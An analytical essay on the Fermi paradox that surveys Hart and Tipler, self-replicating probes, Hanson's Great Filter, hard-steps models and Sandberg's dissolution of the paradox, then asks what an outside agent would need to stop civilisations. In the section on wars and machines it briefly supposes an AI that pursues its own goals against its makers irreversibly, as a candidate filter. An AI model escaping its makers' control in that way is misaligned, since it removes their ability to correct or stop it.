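# Whether an outside agent could stop civilisations before they spread into space

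## Why the absence of visible aliens needs explaining

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the reasons for expecting visible extraterrestrial civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. The Galaxy holds a few hundred billion stars, many of them older than the Sun, and on most estimates a civilisation that learned to travel between stars could have crossed it long before humans existed. Yet nobody has found a settlement, a machine or a signal. The proposed explanations range from the rarity of life to nuclear war, and a smaller group involves an agent with its own goals that stops civilisations before they spread. Nobody has observed such an agent. Whether one is worth considering depends partly on how strong the case is that the absence needs explaining, and that case rests on several premises, each of which could be false independently of the others.

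### Fermi's question

In the summer of 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi was having lunch at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. In the middle of a conversation about something else, he asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Eric Jones published letters from the three surviving witnesses in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985). He dated the lunch with the help of a New Yorker cartoon Konopinski remembered, which showed little green men stealing the city's trash cans.

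In their letters, York and Teller gave different accounts of what came next. York remembered Fermi making a chain of estimates about earthlike planets, life, humans and the duration of high technology, and concluding from them that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York also thought Fermi had suggested that they hadn't come because interstellar flight is impossible, nobody judges it worth the effort, or technological civilisations don't last long enough. But he called his memory of these explanations hazy and told Jones to discount it. Teller remembered hardly any discussion.

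Fermi left a question and perhaps a sketch of an argument. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had noticed the puzzle by 1933, according to *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013). Robert Gray, in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), objects to the name "Fermi paradox". He says that Fermi doubted the feasibility of interstellar travel, and that the inference "they are not here; therefore they do not exist" belongs to Michael Hart, who published it in 1975, and Frank Tipler, who extended it. Gray seems to be right about the credit, though the name is still in common use.

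### How many civilisations to expect

The estimates that York remembered look very like a formula that the radio astronomer Frank Drake devised about a decade later, to guess how many civilisations in the Galaxy might be sending signals. The Drake equation is

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

where R is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of stars with planets, ne the number of planets suitable for life in each such system, fl the fraction of those planets on which life arises, fi the fraction of living worlds that produce intelligence, and fc the fraction of those that develop radio. L is the average lifetime, in years, of a civilisation that communicates.

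In *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (Physics Today, March 1982), the pathologist Leonard Ornstein quoted Drake's own values for the first six terms of the Drake equation as 1, ½, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Their product is 1, so the number of civilisations, N, equals their average lifetime in years, L. If civilisations last ten thousand years on average, ten thousand of them are broadcasting now. Ornstein thought this wildly generous. He offered his own guesses for the origin of life and of intelligence, though he admitted they were somewhat facetious. They cut the result by a factor of a trillion, which would leave the Galaxy empty but for a fluke. The equation is a good way of laying out what nobody knows, but it can't settle the matter while estimates of its biological terms vary this widely.

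The Drake equation represents the fate of civilisations through L, the length of time they remain detectable. If L is small, few civilisations are detectable at any one time, even if life is common. But the equation has no term for spreading. It counts a civilisation with a thousand colonies once and leaves out the chance that the colonies outlive their founders. Hart's argument starts from that omission and requires far fewer civilisations than Drake's optimistic values produce.

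### The argument of Hart and Tipler

Hart (1975) began *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* with an observation he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He argued that if such beings existed in the Galaxy, they would eventually have developed space travel and settled it, as humans settled the Earth. The argument requires four premises: travel between stars is possible, crossing the Galaxy takes little time compared with its age, some civilisation would try, and we see nobody.

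Hart considered a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. A one-way trip to Sirius would take 88 years, so the crew must live very long, sleep through the trip, be robots, or pass the ship on to their children. Fuel is less of a problem than one might think. At that speed, a ship of mass M has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 Fc², and Hart assumed that a third of this becomes the ship's kinetic energy. Setting the two equal gives F = 2.14 M, so the ship and fuel together have a mass of 3.14 M. The ship also has to brake at the far end, which multiplies the starting mass by 3.14 again, to nearly 10 M, or about nine tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship.

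Drake, replying to Tipler in the same issue of Physics Today, estimated that a craft able to mine and build at its destination would weigh hundreds of tons or more. Travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 10²² joules, roughly the energy the United States produced in a century. These figures made the enterprise look absurd, but they don't contradict Hart's calculation, which gives a ratio rather than a total. Whether the total is prohibitive depends on how rich civilisations become over thousands of years. Drake also questioned the motive, arguing that even a civilisation with cheap energy would have more appealing uses for it.

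Hart's paper is best known for its estimate of how long a spacefaring species would take to cross the Galaxy. He imagined expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, with each colony later sending out expeditions of its own. If nobody pauses, the frontier moves outward at the speed of the ships, a tenth of light speed, and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage takes before launching its own expeditions, the time roughly doubles. Hart rounded up to two million years and compared this with the Galaxy's age of about ten billion years, which is 5,000 times as long. Timing could explain the absence of visitors only if the second spacefaring species appeared within two million years of the first.

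Slower estimates leave this premise mostly intact. *Eternity in six hours* gives 50 million to a billion years for settling the galactic disk. The astronomer Jason Wright, as reported in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026), calculates that craft no faster than the Voyager probes could have reached every star within two billion years. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, cites a figure that stars in the Galaxy's habitable zone are on average 1.8 billion years older than the Sun. That head start is over a thousand times longer than settlement would take at Hart's pace, though slightly too short at Voyager's. This looks like the safest of the four premises, provided that ships can reach roughly a tenth of light speed.

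### Self-replicating probes

Tipler, a mathematical physicist, considered machines instead of settlers. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material. After reaching a star, it mines an asteroid or a moon, builds more probes and launches them at the next stars, where the process repeats. In a passage quoted in Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out von Neumann probes?*, Tipler credits the mathematician John von Neumann with proving that such a machine is possible in theory. The approach is attractive because the senders pay only for the first few probes, enough to be sure that one succeeds in copying itself. Tipler allowed 300 million years for the probes to fill the Galaxy.

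Doubling explains why so few are enough. If every probe makes two successors, the thirty-eighth generation has more than 270 billion members, about one for each star in the galaxy. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas did the first quantitative engineering study of such a probe before Tipler popularised the idea. His paper *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* estimated that a generation would take about a thousand years to build. Thirty-eight generations of building would then take 38,000 years, so the time needed to spread depends far more on distance than on construction.

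All this assumes that someone can build a self-replicating probe. Jonathan Katz, another of Tipler's critics in 1982, wrote that no existing machine was closer to reproducing itself than an abacus was. Ellery reports 3D-printed electric motors and regards self-replication as imminent. But a motor is only one part of a self-replicating factory, which would have to make all its parts from rock, including the electronics, and work unattended after a journey of decades or longer. Living things show that self-replication is possible in principle, but no one has shown that engineers can make it work in an asteroid belt.

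### Would anyone try, and would we know?

Hart's argument for the third premise is simple and hard to refute. A preference for contemplation over travel might explain why the advanced inhabitants of some planet of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC. But it must also explain why they stayed there in 599,000 BC and every later millennium, and why every other civilisation did the same, whatever its biology or politics, because one exception is enough to fill the Galaxy. The underlying idea is that alien species will not all behave the same way, which the writer and astronomer David Brin called the principle of non-exclusiveness.

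Drake objected that this treats the possible as inevitable. Nobody has data on the sociology of extraterrestrials, so nobody knows how often the exceptions occur. Settlement could also be partial. In Geoffrey Landis's percolation model, which Ellery describes, some colonies establish others and some don't, so settled regions form clusters with gaps between them, and the Earth could lie in a gap. Ellery replies that self-replicating probes would visit the gaps too, because they explore rather than settle, but this holds only while the probes follow their programme.

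The last premise, that we see nobody, covers claims of very different strength. Few astronomers dispute Fact A, which concerns settlers on Earth. The absence of signals is less certain because searches have been limited. By Gray's count in Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015), surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 GHz of the radio spectrum and targeted searches of 800 stars had covered 2 GHz, out of a terrestrial microwave window that runs from 1 to 10 GHz. Most searches observe any one position for only minutes. Nor has anyone mapped the Solar System finely enough to rule out a small, dormant probe. Freitas, who worked on such probes, concluded in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) that the inference from absence is logically invalid and that the observations don't support it. His objection has some force against treating the inference as a proof, but the inference survives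 as a probabilistic argument. It is strongest against civilisations that settle planets and rebuild star systems, because those would be hard to miss.

### Hanson's Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson started from this kind of civilisation and looked beyond the Galaxy to our whole past light cone, the region of space and time from which light has had time to reach us. Astronomers see a galaxy a hundred million light-years away as it was a hundred million years ago, so a civilisation that arose there yesterday lies outside the cone, and our failure to see it is not evidence that it doesn't exist. Inside the cone, Hanson counted about a billion trillion stars. None of them seems to have produced a civilisation that spread at close to the speed of light and remade what it reached, and astronomers explain what they see with lifeless physics.

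Something must therefore make it extremely improbable that lifeless matter leads to a civilisation that spreads visibly and lastingly through space. Hanson called it the Great Filter. He divided the path into nine stages, without claiming that the list was complete:

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
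5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. animals with large brains that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. a colonisation explosion

At least one transition between stages must be far harder than it looks. The filter is early if the main barrier lies before stage 8, in which case humanity has already passed it, and late if the barrier lies between stages 8 and 9, in which case it is still ahead.

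A late filter is only worth worrying about if civilisations that survive would normally expand, and Hanson argues that they would. His first argument is that competition drives expansion. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could use, and so have human societies. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, its European competitors explored instead. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on competition continuing. Hanson concedes that it does not apply to a society that is no longer internally competitive, and that a world government controlling reproduction, economic growth and the spread of ideas might create one. He doubts that this happens often, but the evidence comes from only one planet.

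Selection also favours expansion. Colonists who travel slowly, linger or decline to reproduce end up outnumbered, so expanders dominate the far future whatever most people wanted at the start. Hanson remarks that crabgrass colonises without having a purpose. But selection needs variation to work on, so it explains why expanders would come to dominate once some exist, without guaranteeing the first one. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that selection favours species that stay at home, because only those that lose their territorial and aggressive habits survive nuclear weapons. Hanson answered that nobody has found a link between aggression in war and readiness to colonise, after allowing for the power of the groups concerned. Hanson's position seems stronger, since Sagan and Newman need the change to reach practically every individual in every surviving civilisation.

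Expansion needs only a few willing colonists. Most of a population could be content to stay where it is or absorbed in virtual reality, and Hanson notes that users of virtual reality would still want more matter and energy for their computers. The colonists would have to be able to afford the journey, so Drake's point about cost applies here too, and the others would have to let them go. Hanson thinks that keeping colonists out of unsettled star systems would be very expensive. Stopping a launch while everybody still lives on one planet would be much cheaper.

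All of these reasons for expecting to see aliens are strongest if many civilisations have reached our stage. It is very hard to believe that a million civilisations each stayed at home for their own reasons, but easy to believe that three did.

### Why an easy past is bad news

The chance that a planet produces a civilisation that expands lastingly into space is the chance that it reaches humanity's stage multiplied by the chance of getting from there to a lasting expansion. The absence of visible aliens limits how large this product can be. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is one planet in a billion. If one planet in a million reaches our stage, as many as one civilisation in a thousand could go on to expand. If one planet in ten does, at most one civilisation in a hundred million can. The easier it is to reach our stage, the lower our own prospects, unless we have some reason to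 think ourselves exceptional. This is why Hanson would count independently evolved life on Mars as bad news. He guessed that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, the steps he thought we understand least.

Humanity has not yet passed the last barrier, even though it has put people in orbit and on the Moon. Passing it means establishing self-sustaining settlements or machines beyond the home planet that can spread to other stars. Astronauts live on supplies from Earth, and the Voyager probes, though on their way out of the Solar System, cannot repair or copy themselves. If all human activity on Earth stopped tomorrow, nothing that humans have launched would carry on the expansion. Humanity is therefore still at stage 8, and its spaceflight so far is not evidence that the filter is early.

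Any late filter has to meet the demand that Hart made of the contemplative Vegans. It must stop practically every civilisation, whatever its biology and politics, and keep doing so. Wars and ecological collapses depend on local circumstances, so some civilisations would probably escape them. But Hart's reasoning assumes that civilisations succeed or fail independently of one another. That assumption would be false if a single power dealt with each of them in turn, or if every civilisation ended up building the same kind of machine and could not control it. This raises the possibility that the barrier is something that acts on purpose.

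## How strong a filter is needed, and whether one is needed at all

If the steps from lifeless matter to a technological species are improbable enough, there are almost no civilisations for an agent to stop, and biology alone explains why we see none. How improbable those steps would have to be can be calculated.

### Hanson's arithmetic

Hanson puts the number of stars in the observable universe at a billion trillion (10²¹), and at about 10²² in his technical appendix. We see no expansion from any of them, so the chance that a given star produces an expanding civilisation can't be much more than one in 10²². He proposed eleven steps that could together make the chance this small. Nine are biological, one is getting the right planet around the right star, and the last is that a civilisation at our stage doesn't soon destroy itself or permanently ban colonisation. If one case in a hundred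 gets through each step, one in 10²² gets through all eleven. We would then expect one expanding civilisation in the observable universe, or a tenth of one on the lower star count.

The hundred is a logarithmic average, so a step that passes one case in ten thousand makes up for a step that everybody passes. Only the total of 22 factors of ten matters. Hanson warned that even life evolving just once per galaxy would not be enough. That would supply about eleven of the 22 factors, and settlers could still have come from tens of billions of other galaxies. The required total is smaller if travel is slow. If nobody can cross between galaxies, the absence of settlers here requires only about eleven factors of ten.

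Hanson places twenty of the filter's 22 factors of ten in our past. An agent that stops civilisations could account for the remaining two, but so could nuclear war.

### Picking five locks in an hour

The biological steps in this sum are hard steps, which means that their expected time far exceeds the time available. They work by trial and error, with a constant small chance of success per million years, and failing today doesn't spoil the chances for tomorrow. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983. Hanson illustrated its odd consequence for timing with five locks that someone has to open in order, within an hour, by trying combinations. The locks have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each. By a rough calculation, only about one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. Hanson gave the average time that each lock takes in those rare successes:

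| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth, yet in successful attempts both take about a quarter of an hour. This is because a lock that needs a hundred hours on average is almost as likely to open in the last minute of the hour as in the first. If f is the chance of success per unit of time, the probability density for finishing at time t is f e^(−ft), which is approximately f while ft is small. For several hard steps, the joint density is approximately the product of their f's, which doesn't depend on the durations. Making a hard lock harder therefore reduces the number of successful attempts but hardly changes how long each lock takes in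 them.

We could only have evolved on a planet where every necessary step happened in time, so the time a step took here is a poor guide to how long it usually takes. Life appeared within roughly half a billion years of the Earth's cooling, and Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, take this as a hint that the origin of life may not be the filter. The inference is weak, because half a billion years is an ordinary time for even a hard step to take on a planet that produced observers. A far shorter time would be real evidence that the step is easy, but the rocks that could show this haven't survived.

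Hanson thought the fossil record fitted hard steps of about 0.3 billion years each. He gave each step a one in a hundred chance of happening in that time by supposing that it would normally take about thirty billion years. But he allowed each step its own 0.3 billion years, whereas in the lock model the steps share one window, and a quick step leaves more time for the others. For n steps with expected time τ in a window W, the chance of finishing is about (W/τ)ⁿ/n!. Nine steps of thirty billion years each then have a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁵ of fitting into three billion years. That is almost three thousand times Hanson's one in 10¹⁸, so the filter is weaker than he calculated by that factor. An expected time of about seventy billion years per step would give one in 10¹⁸, and Hanson could have assumed that value instead, since nobody has measured any of these times.

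### Were the steps hard?

Carter believed in hard steps because of a coincidence in timing. Observers took about five billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun's main lifetime is about ten billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, a biological timescale would have to match an unrelated astronomical one by luck. But if it usually takes far longer, it will tend to appear late on the few planets where it appears at all, as it did on ours. Carter chose this last possibility because he could think of no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed.

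In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (preprint 2024, final version 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues suggest that each evolutionary step came soon after the environment permitted it, and that we appeared late because the Earth took most of its history to become habitable for beings like us. Long-term human settlement requires at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level of oxygen, and an open fire requires nearly 88 per cent. The atmosphere reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history to date had passed. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but still more than the air contained during roughly the first half of that history.

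The other argument for hard steps is that they seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They show that a step can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have taken it and died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic organelles some 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, and it has three known species. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know that the step had happened twice. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have occupied the niche and kept later ones out. For example, life probably ruined the conditions for a second origin when it filled the air with oxygen.

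Mills and colleagues don't claim to refute the hard-steps model, and they allow that the rise of oxygen might have been a lucky geological event. Their account removes the need to infer hard steps from our late arrival, but it doesn't show that any step was easy. A chemical accident that happens on one planet in 10¹⁵ would leave the same record on that planet. Earth's remaining lifetime doesn't settle whether there were hard steps either. Hanson's spacing predicts about 0.3 billion more years of habitability, while the models that Mills and colleagues cite give land plants or the whole biosphere another 1.0 to 1.9 billion. The longer estimates count against nine short steps but would fit four or five longer ones quite well.

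Biologists haven't settled whether the evolution of intelligent life required hard steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks, which is close to the pair of hard steps that Carter first suggested. However, *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) treats a well-known model of expanding civilisations that relies on hard steps as weakened by the criticism from Mills and colleagues.

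If Mills and colleagues are right, most of the early filter disappears. They expect technological life to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, unless the right starting conditions, such as a planet's mass and chemistry, are very rare. They also write that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model. That claim seems mistaken, because if technological life evolves easily, the filter moves into the future, where an agent could be responsible for it.

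### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

All of this assumes that an empty sky needs a special explanation, which Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) deny in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. People who use the Drake equation usually multiply together one best guess for each factor. Even if they add that the answer is very uncertain, their calculation treats every factor as known exactly.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If each is set to 0.1, the best single guess, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in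 21.45 per cent of draws. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies raises it to that level. The median draw has an expected number of about nine, and a few low factors are enough to bring that below one.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first collected published estimates of each factor and recombined them at random. This gave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then replaced the published estimates with ranges they thought the science could support, and the chances rose to 52 and 38 per cent. The mean number of civilisations in the Galaxy was 27 million, and the median was 0.32.

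These are the odds before anyone looks at the sky. Sandberg and colleagues also calculated how they change with different kinds of negative evidence:

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy whose starlight a civilisation has mostly captured | 66% | 54% |
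| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence hardly changes how strong a filter is needed. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, reach a similar view with a model in which planets move at random between no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" of sending and receiving signals. They estimate the chance that a signal would have reached us during the 65 years in which we could have noticed one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance is below 0.42, and it is below 0.06 if life on other planets typically takes as long to develop as it did on Earth. Their model leaves out settlement, so it doesn't address Hart's argument, but it suggests that no agent is needed to explain why radio telescopes have found nothing.

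### The origin of life carries the result

The figures of 52 and 38 per cent depend mostly on one input, the estimate of how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the rate of the necessary chemical events by the volume and time available for them. The time is uncertain by three orders of magnitude and the volume by twenty, since life might need a whole ocean or only thin films in rare places. The rate could be uncertain by a hundred orders of magnitude or more if the first replicator had to assemble by chance. They represented the combined uncertainty with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of fifty orders of magnitude.

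With the other factors at their middle values, the Galaxy would have about 3,000 civilisations if every suitable planet produced life. Sandberg and colleagues count us as alone in the observable universe if there are fewer than 10⁻¹⁰ civilisations per galaxy, which would require life to arise on fewer than about one suitable planet in 30 trillion. Their curve for how often life arises has a standard deviation of fifty factors of ten, so this threshold is only about a quarter of a standard deviation below the centre, and about 39 per cent of the curve lies below it. Their result depends almost entirely on the width of this curve. If the standard deviation is cut to five factors of ten and nothing else changes, the chance that we are alone falls to roughly 30 per cent for the Galaxy and below 1 per cent for the observable universe. If life arises on at least one suitable planet in a hundred,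 the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is exactly zero, because even the lowest values they allow for the other factors can't make the number of civilisations small enough.

Part of the case for such a wide curve is an analogy with protein folding, where a blind search through all possible shapes would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. The first replicators were not the product of evolution, but they may have had catalysts that nobody has identified, in which case a blind search is the wrong comparison. The method is also lopsided. The fraction of planets with life can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily small, so extra uncertainty mostly lengthens the lower tail. Imagining a new route to life could therefore widen the range and make life look rarer, even though another route can only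 make life more likely.

Sandberg and colleagues have partial answers. Their curve gives a 50 per cent chance that life is nearly universal, and moving its centre up by ten orders of magnitude changes the result little. Even with the most optimistic published values for every other factor, they get a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 32 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. In a Q&A about the paper, Sandberg responds to the objection that the published guesses were garbage. He agrees that they are probably too narrow and too optimistic, but says this makes the test conservative, because even these guesses leave a good chance of an empty galaxy.

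The general point seems right. A paradox requires confidence that life and intelligence aren't extremely rare, and nobody has grounds for that confidence. The percentages are much less trustworthy, above all the 38 per cent, which depends almost entirely on how wide the authors made one curve.

### What is left for an agent to do

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is poor evidence for a late filter. When they take it into account, their median estimate for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their median estimate for a civilisation's lifetime falls by less than half. The fraction of planets with life changes more because it is the most uncertain term in their calculation. But they let the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable vary only between 1% and 100%. An agent that stopped all but one civilisation in a billion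 would push the fraction far below that range, so the calculation excludes such an agent by assumption. They acknowledge that the conclusion could change if this fraction turned out to be radically uncertain, and proposing such an agent is one way to argue that it is.

Even so, the possibility that the Galaxy is empty takes away most of the support that the absence of settlers could give to the idea of an agent. The case for an agent depends almost entirely on how sure we were beforehand that there were civilisations for it to stop. Suppose, for simplicity, that an empty galaxy and a reliable agent are the only two explanations for the absence of settlers, and that someone gives the agent a 1 per cent chance of existing if there are civilisations to stop. If that person starts with a 52 per cent probability that we are alone in the Galaxy, they should end up giving the agent a probability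 of about 1 per cent. If they start with only a one in a thousand chance that we are alone, they should end up at about 91 per cent.

The views also differ in how reliable the agent must be. On Hanson's allocation, ten to a hundred civilisations reach our stage in the observable universe, and an agent that stops 99 in a hundred of them is reliable enough. But they would typically be billions of light-years apart, so it is hard to see how one travelling power could deal with them all. Something that each civilisation produces itself, such as an AI, wouldn't have that difficulty.

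If Mills and colleagues are right and starting conditions like the Earth's are common, stopping 99 civilisations in a hundred is far from enough. If one star in a million produces a civilisation at our stage, this Galaxy would have had a few hundred thousand of them, and the observable universe about 10¹⁶. An agent, or a kind of agent that arises repeatedly, would need to have had no lasting failures close enough for us to see.

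## What an agent must do to count as the filter

An outside agent is a goal-directed system that is separate from a civilisation and stops it from reaching space. "Goal-directed" means that the system chooses its actions by their results and tries something else if its first attempt fails. It need not be conscious. A fleet of automatic probes or an alien government would qualify.

An agent can halt a civilisation in three ways: destroy it, confine it to its home planet or star system, or freeze its technology at a level too low for travel between stars. An agent that destroys a civilisation may have to do so again, because the planet could later produce another technological species. Confining a civilisation or freezing its technology leaves a population that may still want to leave, so the agent has to keep watch for as long as that population lasts.

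### Gamma-ray bursts

A gamma-ray burst is a flash of radiation, usually seconds to a minute long, that astronomers attribute to collapsing stars or merging neutron stars. It has no goals, so it isn't an agent, but it could in principle be an outside filter. *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (Annis, 1999) estimated from the roughly 300 bursts detected each year that an average galaxy has one every three million years. Annis argued that bursts used to be much more frequent, and put the present interval in our Galaxy at about 220 million years. He assumed that each burst kills most land life throughout the Galaxy, probably by destroying the ozone that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. He also estimated that intelligence takes about 200 million years to evolve from early land animals, so for most of the Galaxy's history the next burst came too soon. On his account,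 the interval is now long enough, and civilisations should be appearing all over the Galaxy at about the same time.

This model links the fates of all civilisations without anyone intending it. *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007) estimates that bursts would synchronise extinctions on different planets to within about 10,000 years, the time the radiation takes to spread. But their lethal range may be too short to do this across the whole Galaxy. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, notes that a burst can sterilise planets only within a few kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,300 light years), and that even this is disputed.

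Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy*, estimated how often a burst could have ended our own line of descent. A burst that delivers 100 kilojoules per square metre destroys more than 90 per cent of the ozone, exposing the surface to much more ultraviolet light for up to a decade. Earlier work put the chance that such a burst hit the Earth in the past 500 million years at about 50 per cent. However, there was little ozone to lose before about 540 million years ago. Water and soil block ultraviolet light, and for most of the time since then our ancestors lived in the sea, or on land in burrows and by night. That leaves at most 200 million years of danger, in which Sade and colleagues expect 0.35 lethal bursts at our distance from the galactic centre, or about a 30 per cent chance of at least one.

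They also expect that another lineage would have caught up within about 100 million years. The danger is high only within 1.2 kiloparsecs of the galactic centre, and the Earth is about 8.5 kiloparsecs from it. Their reasoning relies on the history of a single planet, but the margin is wide. A hazard that most planets like ours would escape can't be the filter, because the filter must stop almost all of them.

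Natural hazards also threaten civilisations only up to a certain level of technology. *Long-Term Prospects* (2016) assumes that truly advanced societies could engineer protection against cosmic explosions, and Annis thought a gamma-ray burst unlikely to kill an advanced civilisation. Unlike a star, an agent might change its attack to overcome such defences, so the definition requires it to have goals.

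### Wars, machines and careless settlers

Nuclear war is neither external nor an agent. The governments that fight it have goals, but they belong to the civilisation that the war ends. The war itself has no goal that it would pursue by other means if the missiles failed.

An AI that a civilisation builds itself is harder to classify. It can still be an outside agent, because "outside" here refers to whose goals the system pursues, not where it was made. An AI that launches missiles on a general's orders is part of a weapon, so that case counts as nuclear war. An AI that pursues its own goals against its makers is a separate agent. Systems that carry out an instruction their makers have come to regret fall in between. A workable test is whether the civilisation can still reverse the decision. If it can't, the system counts as an outside agent.

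*"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Berezin, 2018) suggests that the first life to achieve interstellar travel eradicates all its competitors without noticing them, as a by-product of its own expansion, much as a construction crew demolishes an anthill. The settlers need not be hostile, and even if they are careful, their self-replicating probes may not be. Such a settler counts as an outside agent because the definition requires that the system have goals and that its action stop others, but not that stopping them be the goal.

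Berezin's settler would be extremely conspicuous, since it takes over every star system it can reach. He argues that we see no such settler because we are the first. Anyone who came later would have found the Galaxy occupied or would never have evolved, so anyone who can ask why no settler is visible must be early. But if we are first, the settler hasn't stopped anybody yet, so an agent isn't the cause of the present silence. Berezin is therefore predicting what our descendants will do to everyone else. He calls that future worse than extinction and hopes he is wrong.

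To account for an empty sky, an agent must reach practically all civilisations in time and stop them. It must also remain unseen and keep this up for as long as civilisations have been arising.

### Reliability

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations in the Galaxy have reached our stage, and that something stops each of them with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it stops them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. On average ten escape, and one is enough to fill the Galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues make this point against explanations in which civilisations destroy themselves, arguing that a mechanism that stops 99 per cent of them does little to resolve the paradox. For an even chance of stopping all 1,000, the failure rate must be below about one in 1,400. For a million civilisations, it must be below about one in 1.4 million.

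With a shared cause, by contrast, adding civilisations doesn't add chances of escape, because the same cause stops them all. If someone has a 27 per cent credence that a single cause stops every civilisation, their credence that every civilisation is stopped should be at least 27 per cent, whether there are a thousand civilisations or a billion. The main theoretical attraction of a single agent is that it explains the outcome with one fact about the Galaxy instead of a very large number of separate failures.

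But an agent isn't the only possible shared cause. If starships can't survive the journey, for instance, every civilisation stays at home for the same reason. Uncertainty about a chance of escape that all civilisations share has some of the same effect. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, treat planets as independent trials that all have the same unknown chance of success, and compare different starting assumptions about that chance. Two of these assumptions can be applied to escape alone. If the chance of escape is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that none of 1,000 civilisations escapes is one in 1,001. If every order of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is equally likely, the probability is about 97 per cent. The second assumption makes the silence unsurprising without any agent, but only because it treats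 extremely small chances of escape as typical from the start. Verendel and Häggström call their cut-off at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ somewhat arbitrary.

Even if a single agent attacks every civilisation, some may survive. If it attacks 1,000 civilisations, and each attack has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of stopping them all is only 0.00004. The agent therefore has to be able to try again. Three independent attempts on each civilisation would cut the failure rate to one in a million and raise the chance of stopping all 1,000 to 0.999. Unlike a gamma-ray burst, an agent can repeat a failed attack, but it has to be close enough to do so before the civilisation spreads into space.

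### Reach

Suppose the agent keeps a post d light years from a young civilisation and sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light. The civilisation's first radio signals take d years to reach the post, and the ships take another 10d years to arrive, so the response takes 11d years. If the civilisation could spread too far to be stopped within 300 years of its first signals, the post can't be more than about 27 light years away. The 300 years are only a guess, but humanity has already used radio for more than a century.

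About 240 million posts, each covering a sphere with a radius of 27 light years, would be needed to cover the region where Forgan's simulations place civilisations. That region is a ring of the Galaxy between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the centre and 2 kiloparsecs thick. Its volume is about 14 trillion cubic light years, and each sphere holds about 85,000, so some 160 million spheres would match the ring's volume. The rest are needed because the spheres must overlap to leave no gaps. Hart counted a hundred stars within about 20 light years of the Sun, and at that density each post would cover roughly 250 stars.

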